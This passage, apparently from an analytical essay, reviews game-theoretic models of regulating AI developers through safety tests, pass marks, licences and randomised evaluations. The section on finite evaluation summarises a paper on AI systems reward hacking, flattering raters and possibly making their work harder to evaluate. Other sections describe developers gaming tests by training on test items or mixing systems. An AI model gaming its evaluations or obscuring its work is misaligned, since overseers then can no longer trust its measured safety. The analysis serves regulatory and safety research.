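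Holmstrom and Milgrom developed the theory of such competing tasks, with teachers as their main example. Supporters of paying teachers according to their students' test scores expected the teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that the test measured. That would be a shift between two real goals rather than gaming, because the basic skills are worth having. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a case of gaming from 1989, when a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her students answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own rating.

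They prove that offering no incentive can be best, even when a good measure exists and the agent does not mind risk. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. The job is worthless without some attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality would make the builder spend all their time on finishing punctually, so the homeowner should pay a fixed price. This requires that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, doesn't mind how they divide their time within that amount, and follows the homeowner's wishes when dividing it. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium likewise assumes that an indifferent follower chooses what the leader prefers.

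A developer may have reasons to prefer safety even without a subsidy, such as fear of lawsuits. Suppose it gains 0.1 from each unit of safety without any subsidy, λ is 1.5, and safety work and gaming share one budget. A unit of safety then earns 0.1 + b and a unit of gaming earns 1.5b, so the developer works on safety as long as b is below 0.2. Its safety effort rises from 0.1 with no subsidy to almost 0.3 as b approaches 0.2. Just above 0.2, the developer switches to gaming and its safety effort drops to zero. The score jumps from 0.3 to 0.45 at the same point, so a regulator that watched only the score would think safety had improved.

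Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that, instead of changing the reward, an employer can encourage a task it cannot measure by restricting the activities that compete with it. They argue that such restrictions are most useful where performance is hard to assess. A regulator could similarly ban training on test items, or lower λ by keeping the items secret. Companies have also removed a reward entirely. Gibbons cites the American retailer Sears, which paid its car mechanics according to the profits from the repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary work, and Sears abolished the commissions in 1992.

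### Giving less weight to a score that some developers game better

The models above have one developer whose λ the regulator knows. When developers differ in how well they can game the score, it also becomes less informative about which of them are safe. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies a leader, called the designer, who wants only accuracy. Its examples are search engines, university admissions and credit scores, but the designer could also be a regulator that publishes a safety rating for each developer.

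In that case, each developer has a level of safety, which the rating does not change, and a gaming ability. The rating equals the score multiplied by a weight β (beta), plus a constant. The developer wants a high rating, and inflates its score in proportion to both β and its gaming ability. The designer wants to minimise the average squared difference between the rating and the developer's actual safety. If safety and gaming ability vary equally and independently across developers, and the constant corrects for average inflation, this error is

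(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is large when the rating responds too little to real differences in safety. The second term comes from differences in gaming. It rises steeply with β because a higher weight makes developers inflate their scores more and also adds more of that inflation to the rating.

A naive designer sees that scores from before the rating existed match safety exactly, and sets β = 1. Once developers respond, the error is 1, the same as if every developer received an identical rating. The designer could then estimate the weight again from the new scores. When developers have responded to a weight of β, the best weight for their scores is 1/(1 + β²), so the new weight is 0.5. Developers then game less, and the best weight rises to 0.8. The next adjustment lowers it to 0.61, and repeated adjustment leads to about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. Frankel and Kartik call this the fixed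 point, and it corresponds to a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

A designer who commits in advance should choose a lower weight, about 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.29. The fixed point is the best weight for the scores developers produce in response to it, so lowering the weight slightly causes almost no loss of fit, and the reduction in gaming improves the scores themselves. The designer then has to keep the weight at 0.59, even though 0.74 would fit the resulting scores best. If developers expect the designer to raise the weight, they will game more from the start.

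In this example, commitment reduces the error by only about 9 percent. Frankel and Kartik show that it can reduce the error far more when the developers that are best at gaming are also the least safe. In an extreme case, using the score at the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring it, while the committed designer's ratings are almost perfect. The best weight is lower when the stakes are higher. If the stakes double in the example above, so that each developer inflates its score twice as much at any given weight, the fixed point falls to 0.5 and the best committed weight to about 0.42.

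Many buyers who each interpret a safety score for themselves would end up at the fixed point, because a single buyer who underused the score would make worse choices without changing how developers behave. Frankel and Kartik see this as a possible reason for governments to intervene.

The designer here lowers the weight because developers differ in how well they game the score, not because gaming wastes effort, as in the reward model. If all developers gamed equally well, the designer could subtract the inflation and lose no information. A designer that also cares about the effort wasted on gaming has a stronger reason to keep the weight low, but if it wants to encourage the behaviour that raises the score, the result can reverse. A regulator usually wants both accurate information and more safety work, so Frankel and Kartik's result does not by itself show that it should give the score less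 weight. They also consider only ratings that change in proportion to the score, which excludes pass marks.

### Dimensions that nobody evaluates

A developer can also neglect whatever the evaluation leaves out. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to this problem, but its agent is an AI system and its principal is the system's designer. Applying the theory to a regulator and a developer requires assuming that a company divides its effort as the AI system does. The paper also takes the evaluation as given instead of having the designer choose the best one, and "equilibrium" refers to the agent's best response to that evaluation.

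The quality of the agent's work has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers K of them, which is fewer than N. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort according to the weight it gives each dimension. Let w be a dimension's worth to the designer and r its weight in the evaluation. The agent's weight on a covered dimension is dr + (1 − d)w, and on an uncovered one it is only (1 − d)w. Here d is the "alignment gap", the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goal, drives the agent's behaviour. (The paper uses λ for this gap.)

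Its first theorem proves that if d is above zero, the agent puts less effort into uncovered dimensions than is best for the designer, and the total value of its work is lower than it could be. For example, if there are two equally valuable dimensions, only one of them covered, with w = r = 1, d = 0.5 and quality equal to the square root of effort, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5. The agent spends 80 percent of its effort on the covered dimension, although an even split would be best, and the designer loses about 5 percent of the value it could have had.

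The paper also proposes a "distortion index" for predicting such behaviour before a system is released. The index is the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the dimension's true worth. If human raters reward pleasing answers too generously, for instance, the index for pleasing the user is high, and the paper predicts flattery. The example contradicts the paper's further claim that an index below 1 on a covered dimension means too little effort there. With r = 0.9, the index for the covered dimension is 0.95, yet the agent still spends 78 percent of its effort on it, because its total effort is fixed and what it withdraws from the uncovered dimension goes to the covered one.

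The second theorem concerns AI systems that use tools such as web browsers and databases. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so do many pairs of tools, since the system may use one tool's output wrongly in another. If every pair matters, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluation team that can cover five dimensions per tool would cover 91 percent of the dimensions with 10 tools, but 10 percent with 100. As the number of tools grows, the covered share falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of that number.

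The paper concludes that reward hacking must get worse as a result, but this does not follow from its first theorem. If the example with d = 0.5 is extended to many equally valuable dimensions, the share of value lost peaks at about 6 percent, when the evaluation covers a third of them. The loss then shrinks towards zero as coverage falls further, because a few rewarded dimensions cannot draw much effort away from the many others. The conclusion would hold if, as coverage fell, the evaluation put correspondingly more weight on each dimension it still covered.

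The paper also conjectures that above some level of capability, an AI system will put some of its effort into making its work harder to evaluate, instead of only shifting effort towards what the evaluation covers. It further conjectures that just above this level, a more capable system may leave its designer worse off. The paper gives only a partial argument for each conjecture and leaves experimental tests of its theorems to future work.

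## Pass marks, licences and developers of unknown type

Most safety rules set a pass mark instead of paying developers for each point. A developer gets a licence only if its system reaches the mark. Let τ (tau) be the pass mark and L the value of the licence to the developer. Effort costs s²/2 + g²/2, as it did when the regulator paid for each point.

A developer that wants the licence looks for the cheapest way to score τ. In the cheapest mix, the last point costs as much through safety effort (s) as through gaming (g/λ), so g = λs. Since s + λg has to equal τ,

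s = τ / (1 + λ²)

and the total cost is

τ² / (2(1 + λ²))

The developer applies if this cost is below L, and it has no reason to score more than τ.

Suppose the regulator wants s to be at least 1 in every system it licenses, and a licence is worth 1.5. The regulator cannot observe a developer's type, λ, which is 0 for developers who cannot game the test and 1 for the others.

| Pass mark τ | Safety if λ = 0 | Cost if λ = 0 | Safety if λ = 1 | Cost if λ = 1 | Who applies |
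|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Both |
| 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.45 | 0.85 | 0.72 | Both |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Only λ = 1 |

The regulator has to set the pass mark at 2 to get s = 1 from the developer that games. The developer that cannot game would have to spend 2 to earn a licence worth 1.5, so it leaves the market, while the gamer spends 1 and stays. The highest mark that keeps both in is about 1.73, but the gamer's safety effort is then only 0.87. So no single pass mark keeps both developers in the market and makes both systems safe enough.

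The failure depends on what the regulator wants. A regulator that maximises the surplus, as in the reward model, gets (wτ − τ²/2) / (1 + λ²) from a developer of type λ. This is highest at τ = w for every λ, so a single mark suits all types as long as the licence is valuable enough for every type to apply. But with w = 1, the gamer puts in only half as much safety effort as the other developer. That may be acceptable for fuel efficiency, but it is less so if a system with s below 1 would help people make poisons.

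A regulator that insists on s = 1 can instead offer a choice between a pass mark of 1 with a licence fee of 0.8 and a pass mark of 2 with no fee. The developer that cannot game takes the first option, which costs it 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 rather than 2. The gamer takes the second, which costs it 1 rather than 0.25 + 0.8 = 1.05. Both stay, and both put in a safety effort of 1. This method, which economists call screening, works here because extra points cost the gamer less. However, the regulator has to know both values of λ to set the fee, and the developer that cannot game ends up paying more.

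### Strategic classification

Computer scientists have studied pass marks under the name of strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that the number of books in a household is a good predictor of a child's success at school. If a school used this number to choose pupils, parents could buy books that nobody reads to improve their child's chance of admission.

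"Strategic Classification" calls the leader Jury and the follower Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects each applicant based on its features. Contestant sees the rule and may change an applicant's features at a cost. Jury wants its decisions to be right for the original features. Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant changes an applicant's features only if this costs less than 2.

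For example, suppose applicants have a true quality between 0 and 100, those above 60 deserve a licence, and raising apparent quality by one point costs 0.1. An applicant will then add up to 20 points. If Jury accepts everyone with an apparent quality of at least 60, everyone with a true quality above 40 gets in. If Jury raises the threshold to 80, only applicants with a true quality above 60 will find it worthwhile to reach it, and Jury makes no mistakes. A threshold of 80 would be too high if applicants couldn't raise their apparent quality.

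This requires Jury to know what the changes cost. If each point costs half the applicants 0.2, they will add only 10 points. With a threshold of 80, Jury then rejects applicants in this half who start between 60 and 70, even though they deserve a licence. A threshold of 70 is right for this half, but it lets in applicants from the other half who start between 50 and 60. The model also treats an applicant's true quality as fixed, so every change is gaming. It is therefore a better fit for a developer that has finished its system before the regulator publishes the rule than for one that is still deciding how to train it.

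Jury's payoff counts only correct decisions and leaves out what applicants spend. At the threshold of 80, an applicant at 61 spends 1.9 to get a licence it already deserved, while undeserving applicants spend nothing. The more accurate threshold therefore burdens deserving applicants in a way the naive threshold did not. When costs differ between applicants, the burden is heaviest for those with the highest costs, and some of them give up. Later work has studied these concerns. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) lists 2019 papers on fairness by Hu and colleagues and by Milli and colleagues, and other papers on how to encourage real improvement instead of gaming.

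With many features, Jury can't just choose one number as a threshold, and finding a good rule becomes a computational problem. Jury may also know the right answer only for a sample of applicants. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where the cost of changing features depends on the difference between a value for the new features and a value for the old ones. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra books. With enough examples, the method comes as close as desired to the best possible accuracy. They prove that for general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. They also tested the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with costs meant to reflect the revenue a spammer loses by changing a message. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were quite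 wrong.

### Tests designed for falsification

Raising the pass mark stops working when gaming is so easy that unsafe developers can reach the top of the scale, because any fixed pass mark then lets some of them through. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) finds the best test for this situation. A "designer" commits to the test, an "agent" can secretly falsify what goes into it, and a "receiver" approves or rejects. In the paper's main example, car emissions, the US Environmental Protection Agency is both designer and receiver, and the agent is a manufacturer that can install a device to lower emissions during the test.

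The best test sets a stricter standard than the regulator actually needs. It also gives some systems below the standard a chance of approval just high enough that their developers gain nothing by falsifying results to reach the standard.

Suppose that true safety is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that the regulator's gain from approving a system is the system's true safety minus 60. Approval is worth 1 to the developer, and each falsified point has a fixed cost. With perfect information, the regulator would approve every system above 60, for an average gain of 8 per applicant. The table applies Perez-Richet and Skreta's result to three values of that cost.

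| Cost per falsified point | Standard | Chance of approval above 60 | Chance of approval at 55 | Average gain | Average gain with a fixed pass mark at the same standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 100% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 100% | 10% | 7.97 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 80% | 35% | 5.33 | −10 |

The first row repeats the shifted threshold. In the second row, a developer at 55 could falsify 45 points for 0.9 and gain approval worth 1, for a profit of 0.1. If the test gives it a 10 percent chance of approval without falsifying, it has no reason to falsify. The regulator then approves this system one time in ten instead of every time. In the third row, falsifying costs so little that a fixed pass mark of 100 would let every developer through, which is worse than rejecting them all. The best test also rejects one safe system in five, because a higher chance of approval for top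 scores would lead developers with very unsafe systems to falsify.

In all three rows, developers whose systems are safe but below the standard falsify their results to reach it. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, because it raises the approval rate of safe systems without raising that of unsafe ones, and they prove that every optimal test relies on it. So if a regulator finds safe developers gaming its test, that doesn't show the test was badly designed. The result assumes strong tie-breaking, meaning that developers who are indifferent about falsifying do so if and only if their systems are safe.

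The regulator has to commit to the test but not to the decision that follows. It has no reason to ignore the result, because the average system is worth approving after a favourable result and not after an unfavourable one. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the regulator would gain nothing by also committing to the decision. It may still find it hard to defend a test that deliberately gives a system at 55 a chance of passing.

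Their model assumes that the regulator knows what falsifying costs. It is also of little use when falsifying is free, because the test then conveys no information, unless the regulator can detect how much an agent has falsified. In that case, the regulator can use a test with more than two possible results, in which a good result counts for less the more the agent has falsified. According to Perez-Richet and Skreta, such detection helps most when falsifying is cheap.

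### Unsafe developers that hope to be lucky

An unsafe system can also pass by chance, without any gaming, because a test uses only a sample of requests. If this happens 5 percent of the time, an unsafe developer expects to earn 0.05L by applying, and it will apply whenever this exceeds the fee. If L is 1,000, the fee must be at least 50 to deter it. With a fee of 10, the regulator would have to make the test strict enough to pass only 1 percent of unsafe systems.

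*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for drug approval, with the regulator as "principal" and the drug company as "agent". In its example, a trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5 percent of ineffective drugs and 80 percent of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million and doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million, so it runs the trial even though its drug is no more likely to pass. If companies tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs would be ineffective.

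The regulator in their model offers a menu of licences. The company chooses one, pays for the trial, and may then earn up to a limit that depends on the result. Bates and colleagues call the menu incentive-aligned if no company with an ineffective drug can expect to profit from any licence on it. This holds exactly when, for every licence, the limit divided by the cost of the trial is an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the drug is ineffective.

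Bates and colleagues assume that the regulator doesn't know how common each type is and wants the best worst-case result. They prove that a menu achieves this if and only if it is incentive-aligned. If nearly all potential applicants have ineffective drugs, any menu that lets those applicants profit does more harm than good, but an incentive-aligned menu does no harm because they don't apply. Among incentive-aligned menus, the one containing every incentive-aligned licence is best if the public benefit of an effective drug rises in proportion to the company's earnings.

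A company that knows its drug works and cares only about expected profit will choose an all-or-nothing licence from this menu. The licence gives it the whole market if the evidence is strong enough and nothing otherwise. This is an ordinary pass mark, set so that the probability of an ineffective drug passing equals the cost of the trial divided by the value of the market. If the trial costs 50, that probability is 5 percent for a market worth 1,000 and 0.5 percent for one worth 10,000, so the pass mark is stricter when more money is at stake.

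The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not adjust its standards in this way. Bates and colleagues estimate a company's average profit or loss from submitting a placebo, assuming the trials cost $50 million. If the FDA requires two successful trials, the placebo passes about once in 1,600 attempts. The company loses $44 million on average if approval is worth $10 billion, but gains $13 million if it is worth $100 billion. If one success in two trials were enough, the company would gain $444 million on average even if approval were worth only $10 billion. These calculations simplify the FDA's rules, and the agency has considerable discretion in practice.

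Companies rarely know whether their product works. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model a company with private beliefs about its product and a regulator that weighs wrongful approvals against wrongful rejections. They show that the regulator's errors change in a predictable direction on either side of a critical threshold, which makes the best pass mark easier to find. They also check the model against drug approval data. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) emphasises that a company's attitude to risk matters too. Risk-averse companies with ineffective drugs still stay out of an incentive-aligned scheme, but Bates and colleagues note that some with effective drugs may also stay out.

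In drug approval, much of the deterrence comes from the cost of the trial. Putting 1,000 requests to a chatbot is cheap by comparison. If that test costs $100,000 and the licence is worth $1 billion, the regulator has to keep the chance that an unsafe model passes below 1 in 10,000 or charge a substantial fee. It also has to charge for every attempt. Suppose the licence is worth 1,000, the regulator charges a one-off fee of 50, and an unsafe developer has a 5 percent chance of passing each test. If the developer may take 20 independent tests, it has a 64 percent chance of passing at least one, and so can expect to earn 640 before the fee.

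### The licence theorem

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines which requirements a regulator can enforce with such licences when it can only observe an AI system's outputs. The developer, which the paper calls a "model provider", is the follower. Its type is the probability distribution of the evidence its system produces, such as how often the system refuses a dangerous request. The regulator charges an entry fee and offers a menu of licences, each of which sets the developer's revenue for every possible result, up to a cap.

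A menu has to meet two conditions:

- *Obedience.* A provider that does not comply with the requirement cannot expect to earn more than the fee from any licence on the menu, so it stays out.
- *Feasibility.* Every provider that complies can find at least one licence from which it expects to earn more than the fee, so it applies.

Suppose a system must refuse more than 90 percent of dangerous requests, and the fee is 50. The regulator could test the system on one randomly chosen dangerous request and grant a licence worth 50/0.9, or about 55.6, if the system refuses. A provider with a refusal rate of 90 percent expects to earn 50, just enough to cover the fee. One with a rate of 85 percent expects 47.2 and stays out, and one with a rate of 99 percent expects 55 and applies. Both conditions hold, but a provider that only just complies can expect almost no profit. If it has yet to pay for making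 the system safe, that profit may not cover the cost.

A regulator can offer larger rewards if it uses more requests. In another scheme that Singh and colleagues describe, the provider starts with a licence equal to its fee and bets on its own system before each request. A provider that expects to refuse 99 percent of requests and wants its licence to grow as fast as possible would choose a bet that multiplies the licence by 1.1 after a refusal and by 0.1 after a harmful answer. With a fee of 50 and a cap of 1,000, it reaches the cap after 32 refusals in a row. It takes about 25 refusals to make up for one harmful answer. At a refusal rate of 90 percent, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so a provider that does not comply cannot expect to gain, however many requests the regulator uses.

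The main theorem is that a menu meeting both conditions exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a closed, convex set, which statisticians call a credal set. The set is convex if any mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant, and closed if it includes its own boundary. The requirement of more than 90 percent produces such a set, because the non-compliant rates are all those from 0 to 90 percent inclusive. A requirement of at least 90 percent would not, because a provider at exactly 90 percent would comply but could not expect a profit under any menu that kept out every provider just below 90 percent.

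Convexity is needed because a provider can average the scores of two systems by choosing between them at random. Suppose a regulator tests systems with requests about poisons and about computer break-ins, and requires a system to help with fewer than 10 percent of each. System A helps with 16 percent of the poison requests and none of the break-in requests, and system B does the reverse, so neither complies. But a provider that owns both can toss a coin for each request to decide which system answers it. The combination helps with only 8 percent of each kind, so it complies even though the provider has improved neither system.

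For any licence based on a single request, the expected value for the combination is the average of the expected values for A and B. If neither A nor B can expect to earn more than the fee, the combination can't either. Nor can a single system that helps with 8 percent of each kind of request, because it produces the same evidence. The regulator must therefore either license at least one of A and B or shut out a provider that complies. Whether the coin toss is gaming depends on whether the provider keeps tossing the coin for real users after the test. If it does, those users face a system that helps with 8 percent of each kind of request.

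This example also contradicts a remark by Singh and colleagues that worst-case performance across subgroups meets their condition. In the example, the regulator sets a minimum for the worst category, and two systems that each fail the test combine into one that passes. Safety rules often set such a minimum because a good average does not make up for one dangerous category.

However, the negative half of the theorem depends on what the regulator assumes about how answers are related. Suppose a regulator wants a chatbot to refuse between 40 and 60 percent of borderline medical questions, because too few refusals are dangerous and too many make it useless. The non-compliant rates lie on both sides of this range, so they do not form a convex set, and no licence based on one question works. But the regulator could charge a fee of 50, ask two independent questions, and grant a licence worth 50/0.48,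 or about 104, if the chatbot refuses exactly one. The chance of this is 48 percent at a refusal rate of 40 or 60 percent, higher inside that range and lower outside it, so every compliant provider expects a profit and no other provider does. The theorem rules out such a licence only if the regulator must allow for every possible kind of dependence between the answers.

### The experiments

Singh and colleagues first simulate a provider that mixes evidence from three prohibited distributions over three outcomes. Each distribution gives a different outcome a probability of 0.3 and the other two 0.35, so an equal mixture gives each outcome a probability of one third. A regulator that compares the evidence with each prohibited distribution separately grants the provider a licence, because the mixture differs from all three, but a regulator that also prohibits mixtures does not grant one.

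The second experiment uses Waterbirds, a set of images that a system must sort into water birds and land birds. In the training images, 95 percent of the water birds appear in front of water, so a system can do well by looking at the background. Singh and colleagues treat a system trained in the standard way as non-compliant and one trained to rely less on the background as compliant. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the compliant system's licence grew to the cap, while the non-compliant system could not recover its fee. Nearly all of the difference came from images with an unusual background. But the researchers built the prohibited set from the non-compliant system, mixed with random guessing. The experiment therefore shows that the licence can exclude a system the regulator already has, but it does not test whether the licence would exclude an unfamiliar system that uses the same shortcut.

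In the third experiment, the rates of favourable decisions for two groups must differ by less than 0.6. Two simulated providers favoured the same group. The one with a difference of 0.4 applied, and the one with a difference of 0.6 did not. The requirement is not convex, because two systems that favour opposite groups by 0.6 average out to no difference. The licence depends on a statistic that overstates the difference, so Singh and colleagues accept that it may exclude some providers that narrowly comply. With their numbers, it would exclude every provider with a difference between 0.525 and 0.6.

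### Evidence that the provider cannot change

Neither theory of licensing includes gaming. Bates and colleagues state that no hidden action by the company affects the trial's result. Singh and colleagues implicitly assume the same, since the evidence in their model comes from the provider's true distribution. A provider can mix its systems, but it can't make a system behave better in the test than it does afterwards. Singh and colleagues mention adversarial gaming and overfitting to benchmarks only in an appendix, among the non-statistical challenges.

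If a provider can change the evidence, obedience no longer protects the regulator. Suppose a system refuses 85 percent of dangerous requests from real users but 99 percent of the regulator's requests, because the provider trained it on them. In the betting scheme with a fee of 50 and a cap of 1,000, its licence grows as fast as that of a system that refuses 99 percent everywhere. The provider can spend up to about 950 on gaming and still profit. Raising the fee to 100 would reduce its profit by 50, but it would reduce a safe provider's profit by the same amount, because both expect to pass the test and the fee deters only providers that expect to fail.

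## Keeping the test secret or drawing it at random

A developer can train on the regulator's requests only if it knows what they are. The regulator can make this harder by combining a public rule with a private draw. Suppose it publishes 20,000 dangerous requests and announces that it will pick 1,000 of them at random after the developer has submitted its system. Each request the developer trains on then has only a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in the test. If training on a request takes as much effort as before, λ falls to a twentieth of its value under a published list of 1,000. This is a standard Stackelberg commitment to a mixed strategy, as in the inspection game.

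The regulator can instead hide the rule itself, for example by refusing to say which hazards it tests for or how much each one counts. With no announced policy to respond to, the developer has to act on its beliefs about the rule. Hiding the rule also means the regulator isn't committed to it, since it could change the rule without anyone noticing. A model of this situation needs an extra assumption about what the developer believes, and the accuracy of its predictions depends on that assumption.

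### Announcing three areas or drawing them from ten

Even with a public rule, a random draw is not always better than an announced test. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) shows this for school exams, and the argument carries over to safety tests. Suppose there are ten hazard areas, such as poisons, computer break-ins and fraud, but the regulator can afford to test only three. The regulator pays the developer 10 for each tested area in which the system passes. Passing takes real safety work, which costs the same in every area.

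Suppose the regulator tests three of ten areas and pays the developer 10 for each tested area it has covered. If covering an area costs 2, a developer that knows the three areas in advance covers only those. If the regulator draws the three at random afterwards, each area has a 0.3 chance of being tested, so covering it earns 3 on average. That is more than 2, so the developer covers all ten. The regulator pays 30 in both cases. If covering an area costs 4, the developer covers none under the random draw, because the average payment of 3 is less than the cost. It still covers three under the announced test, since each of them earns 10.

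Lazear concludes that incentives have to be concentrated on people who find it hard to act, so students who find learning hard should know exactly what the exam requires. He compares this to speeding. A few patrol cars in unknown places may be too weak a threat to slow anybody down, but drivers will at least slow down where they know the police are.

As a middle option, the regulator can announce a shortlist of areas and draw the three from it. If the list has n areas, covering one earns the developer 30/n on average, so the developer covers the whole list as long as 30/n exceeds the cost of covering an area.

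| Cost per area | Areas covered, three announced | Areas covered, draw from all ten | Areas covered, best shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a cost of 4, a seven-area shortlist gives more than twice the coverage of the announced test. If the regulator picks a new shortlist at random for each generation of systems, no area is permanently exempt. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) reaches a related result for policing, where randomly timed periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best strategy.

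The regulator has to know the developer's cost to choose the length of the list. Suppose some developers have a cost of 2 and others a cost of 4, and the regulator cannot tell them apart. If it draws the test from all ten areas, the low-cost developers cover all ten and the others cover none. If it draws from a shortlist of seven, every developer covers those seven. The full draw therefore gives more coverage on average only if more than 70 percent of developers are low-cost.

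The form of the reward also affects how many areas the developer covers. Suppose the regulator pays nothing per area, but grants a licence worth 30 to any system that passes in all three areas drawn from the ten. If each area costs 2 to cover, the developer still covers all ten, because leaving one out saves 2 but cuts its chance of a licence to 70 percent, which lowers its expected reward by 9. If passing in two of the three areas is enough, the developer never covers the tenth area, because covering nine already guarantees the licence.

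### Hidden weights

A regulator may also name all the areas it tests but hide how much each counts. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer studied such schemes in 2018 and called them strategic opacity. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, describes the principal in that work as withholding the weights on the performance indicators that determine the reward.

Drawing the test at random can change how a developer spends its budget if the developer dislikes risk. Suppose a developer has a budget of 12 to spend on two areas, and a point of safety costs 1 in area A and 1.5 in area B. If the regulator announces that both areas count equally, the developer spends everything on A and gets 12 points in A and none in B. Suppose instead that only one area will count, with equal odds, and that the regulator reveals which one after the developer has finished. A developer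 that cares only about its average reward still spends everything on A, because the average weights are the same as before. A developer that dislikes risk splits its budget, since it would otherwise get nothing half the time. If it values a reward at its square root, it aims for 7.2 points in A and 3.2 in B.

In this example, hiding the weights works only because the developer dislikes risk. As with a noisy score, the regulator may have to pay the developer more for bearing that risk.

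### A game in which nobody knows every hazard

In the example with ten areas, the regulator knows every area and lacks only the capacity to test them. A real regulator may have no test at all for some hazards. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted the questions in existing benchmarks by the risk categories of the EU AI Act. It found no questions on evading human oversight or on self-replication, and only 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. It found 9,502 on handling several kinds of media, such as text and images.

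Truong and colleagues model this problem as a Stackelberg game in which the evaluator leads and the model developer follows. A task is anything that measures a model's performance, from a single prompt to a whole benchmark. Each side knows of some tasks but can run only those for which it has data, and there may be tasks that neither side knows of. Truong and colleagues assume that developers, who often build private benchmarks, may know of hazards that the evaluator does not.

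The game has three stages:

1. The evaluator publishes a scoring rule and a procedure for drawing tasks from its own set.
2. The developer sees the rule and the procedure, and chooses a model. If the procedure always gives the same tasks, the developer knows those too. Otherwise it has only beliefs about what the evaluator's set contains.
3. The evaluator carries out the draw and publishes the score.

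The developer's payoff is the score. The evaluator's payoff is the model's average performance on all tasks, including the unknown ones, weighted by each task's social relevance, such as how often people encounter it. Every improvement on a tested task is real, so the developer does no gaming in the sense of m = s + λg, and the harm comes from the tasks the developer neglects.

Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator does not know every task, no published fixed set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome. They take the model the developer would choose in response to the fixed set, and some other model. They then add a task, unknown to the evaluator, on which the other model does so well that society would have preferred it. Every fixed test therefore has a bad case, but it can still work well in other cases. For example, if training a chatbot to refuse requests about poisons also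 makes it refuse requests about explosives, a test on poisons alone may do little harm. The same construction works against a random draw if the developer is unaware of the added task, so the theorem alone is no reason to prefer random tests.

The argument for random tests depends on the developer's beliefs. In the simplest version, the evaluator draws one task from its set, with equal probability, and scores the model on it. A developer that maximises its expected score weights each task by how likely it thinks the task is to be drawn. It does not know the evaluator's set, so it may give weight to tasks the evaluator has never heard of.

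In a single round, this effect comes from the secrecy of the set, and the draw adds nothing. A developer that knew the set would respond to a random draw from it just as it would to a published test that averaged over the whole set. If the set is secret, the evaluator could use all of it at once, and the developer would still have only its beliefs to go on. In the example with ten areas, by contrast, the draw makes up for tests the regulator cannot afford. The policy of Truong and colleagues is only partly a public rule, because the evaluator commits to a procedure but applies it to a set that nobody else can see.

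### How much the developer's beliefs matter

Truong and colleagues bound the evaluator's loss by the distance between the developer's beliefs and social relevance. The measure is total variation distance, the share of weight that one would have to move to turn one set of weights into the other. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If scores run from 0 to 1, then

loss ≤ 4 × (distance between beliefs and social relevance)

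A developer that knows every task and believes that the test mirrors social relevance exactly causes no loss at all.

The factor of 4 can be reduced to 2. On each task, the score of the model that would be best for society minus the chosen model's score lies between −1 and 1. Under the developer's beliefs, the average of these differences is at most 0, because the developer chose the model that is best under those beliefs. Moving weight from one task to another changes the average by at most 2 per unit moved, so the loss is at most 2 times the distance. Because the loss can never exceed 1, the published bound is informative only for distances below 1/4, and the tighter bound only for distances below 1/2.

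For example, suppose ten areas are equally relevant and the developer divides one unit of effort among them, with safety in each area equal to the square root of the effort it receives. Spreading effort evenly over all ten gives an average safety of 0.32. If the developer rules out two areas and spreads its effort evenly over the other eight, the average is 0.28. The distance is 0.2, so the loss of about 0.03 is far below both the published bound of 0.8 and the tighter one of 0.4. With a published test on three areas, average safety falls to 0.17.

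In practice, developers also lack data on many of the tasks they expect to be tested on. Truong and colleagues show that when a developer estimates its expected score from a sample of tasks, the upper bound on its error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The developer therefore has no statistical reason to discard any task it has found.

### What repeated tests give away

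A score from a single task is too noisy for comparing models. If a model's results vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the score's error is about 30 points with one task, 10 with nine, and 5 with thirty-six. But in the repeated version of the game, the developer sees each round's tasks after the test. The more tasks the evaluator draws, the faster the developer learns what kinds of task the evaluator has, and the more it specialises in them.

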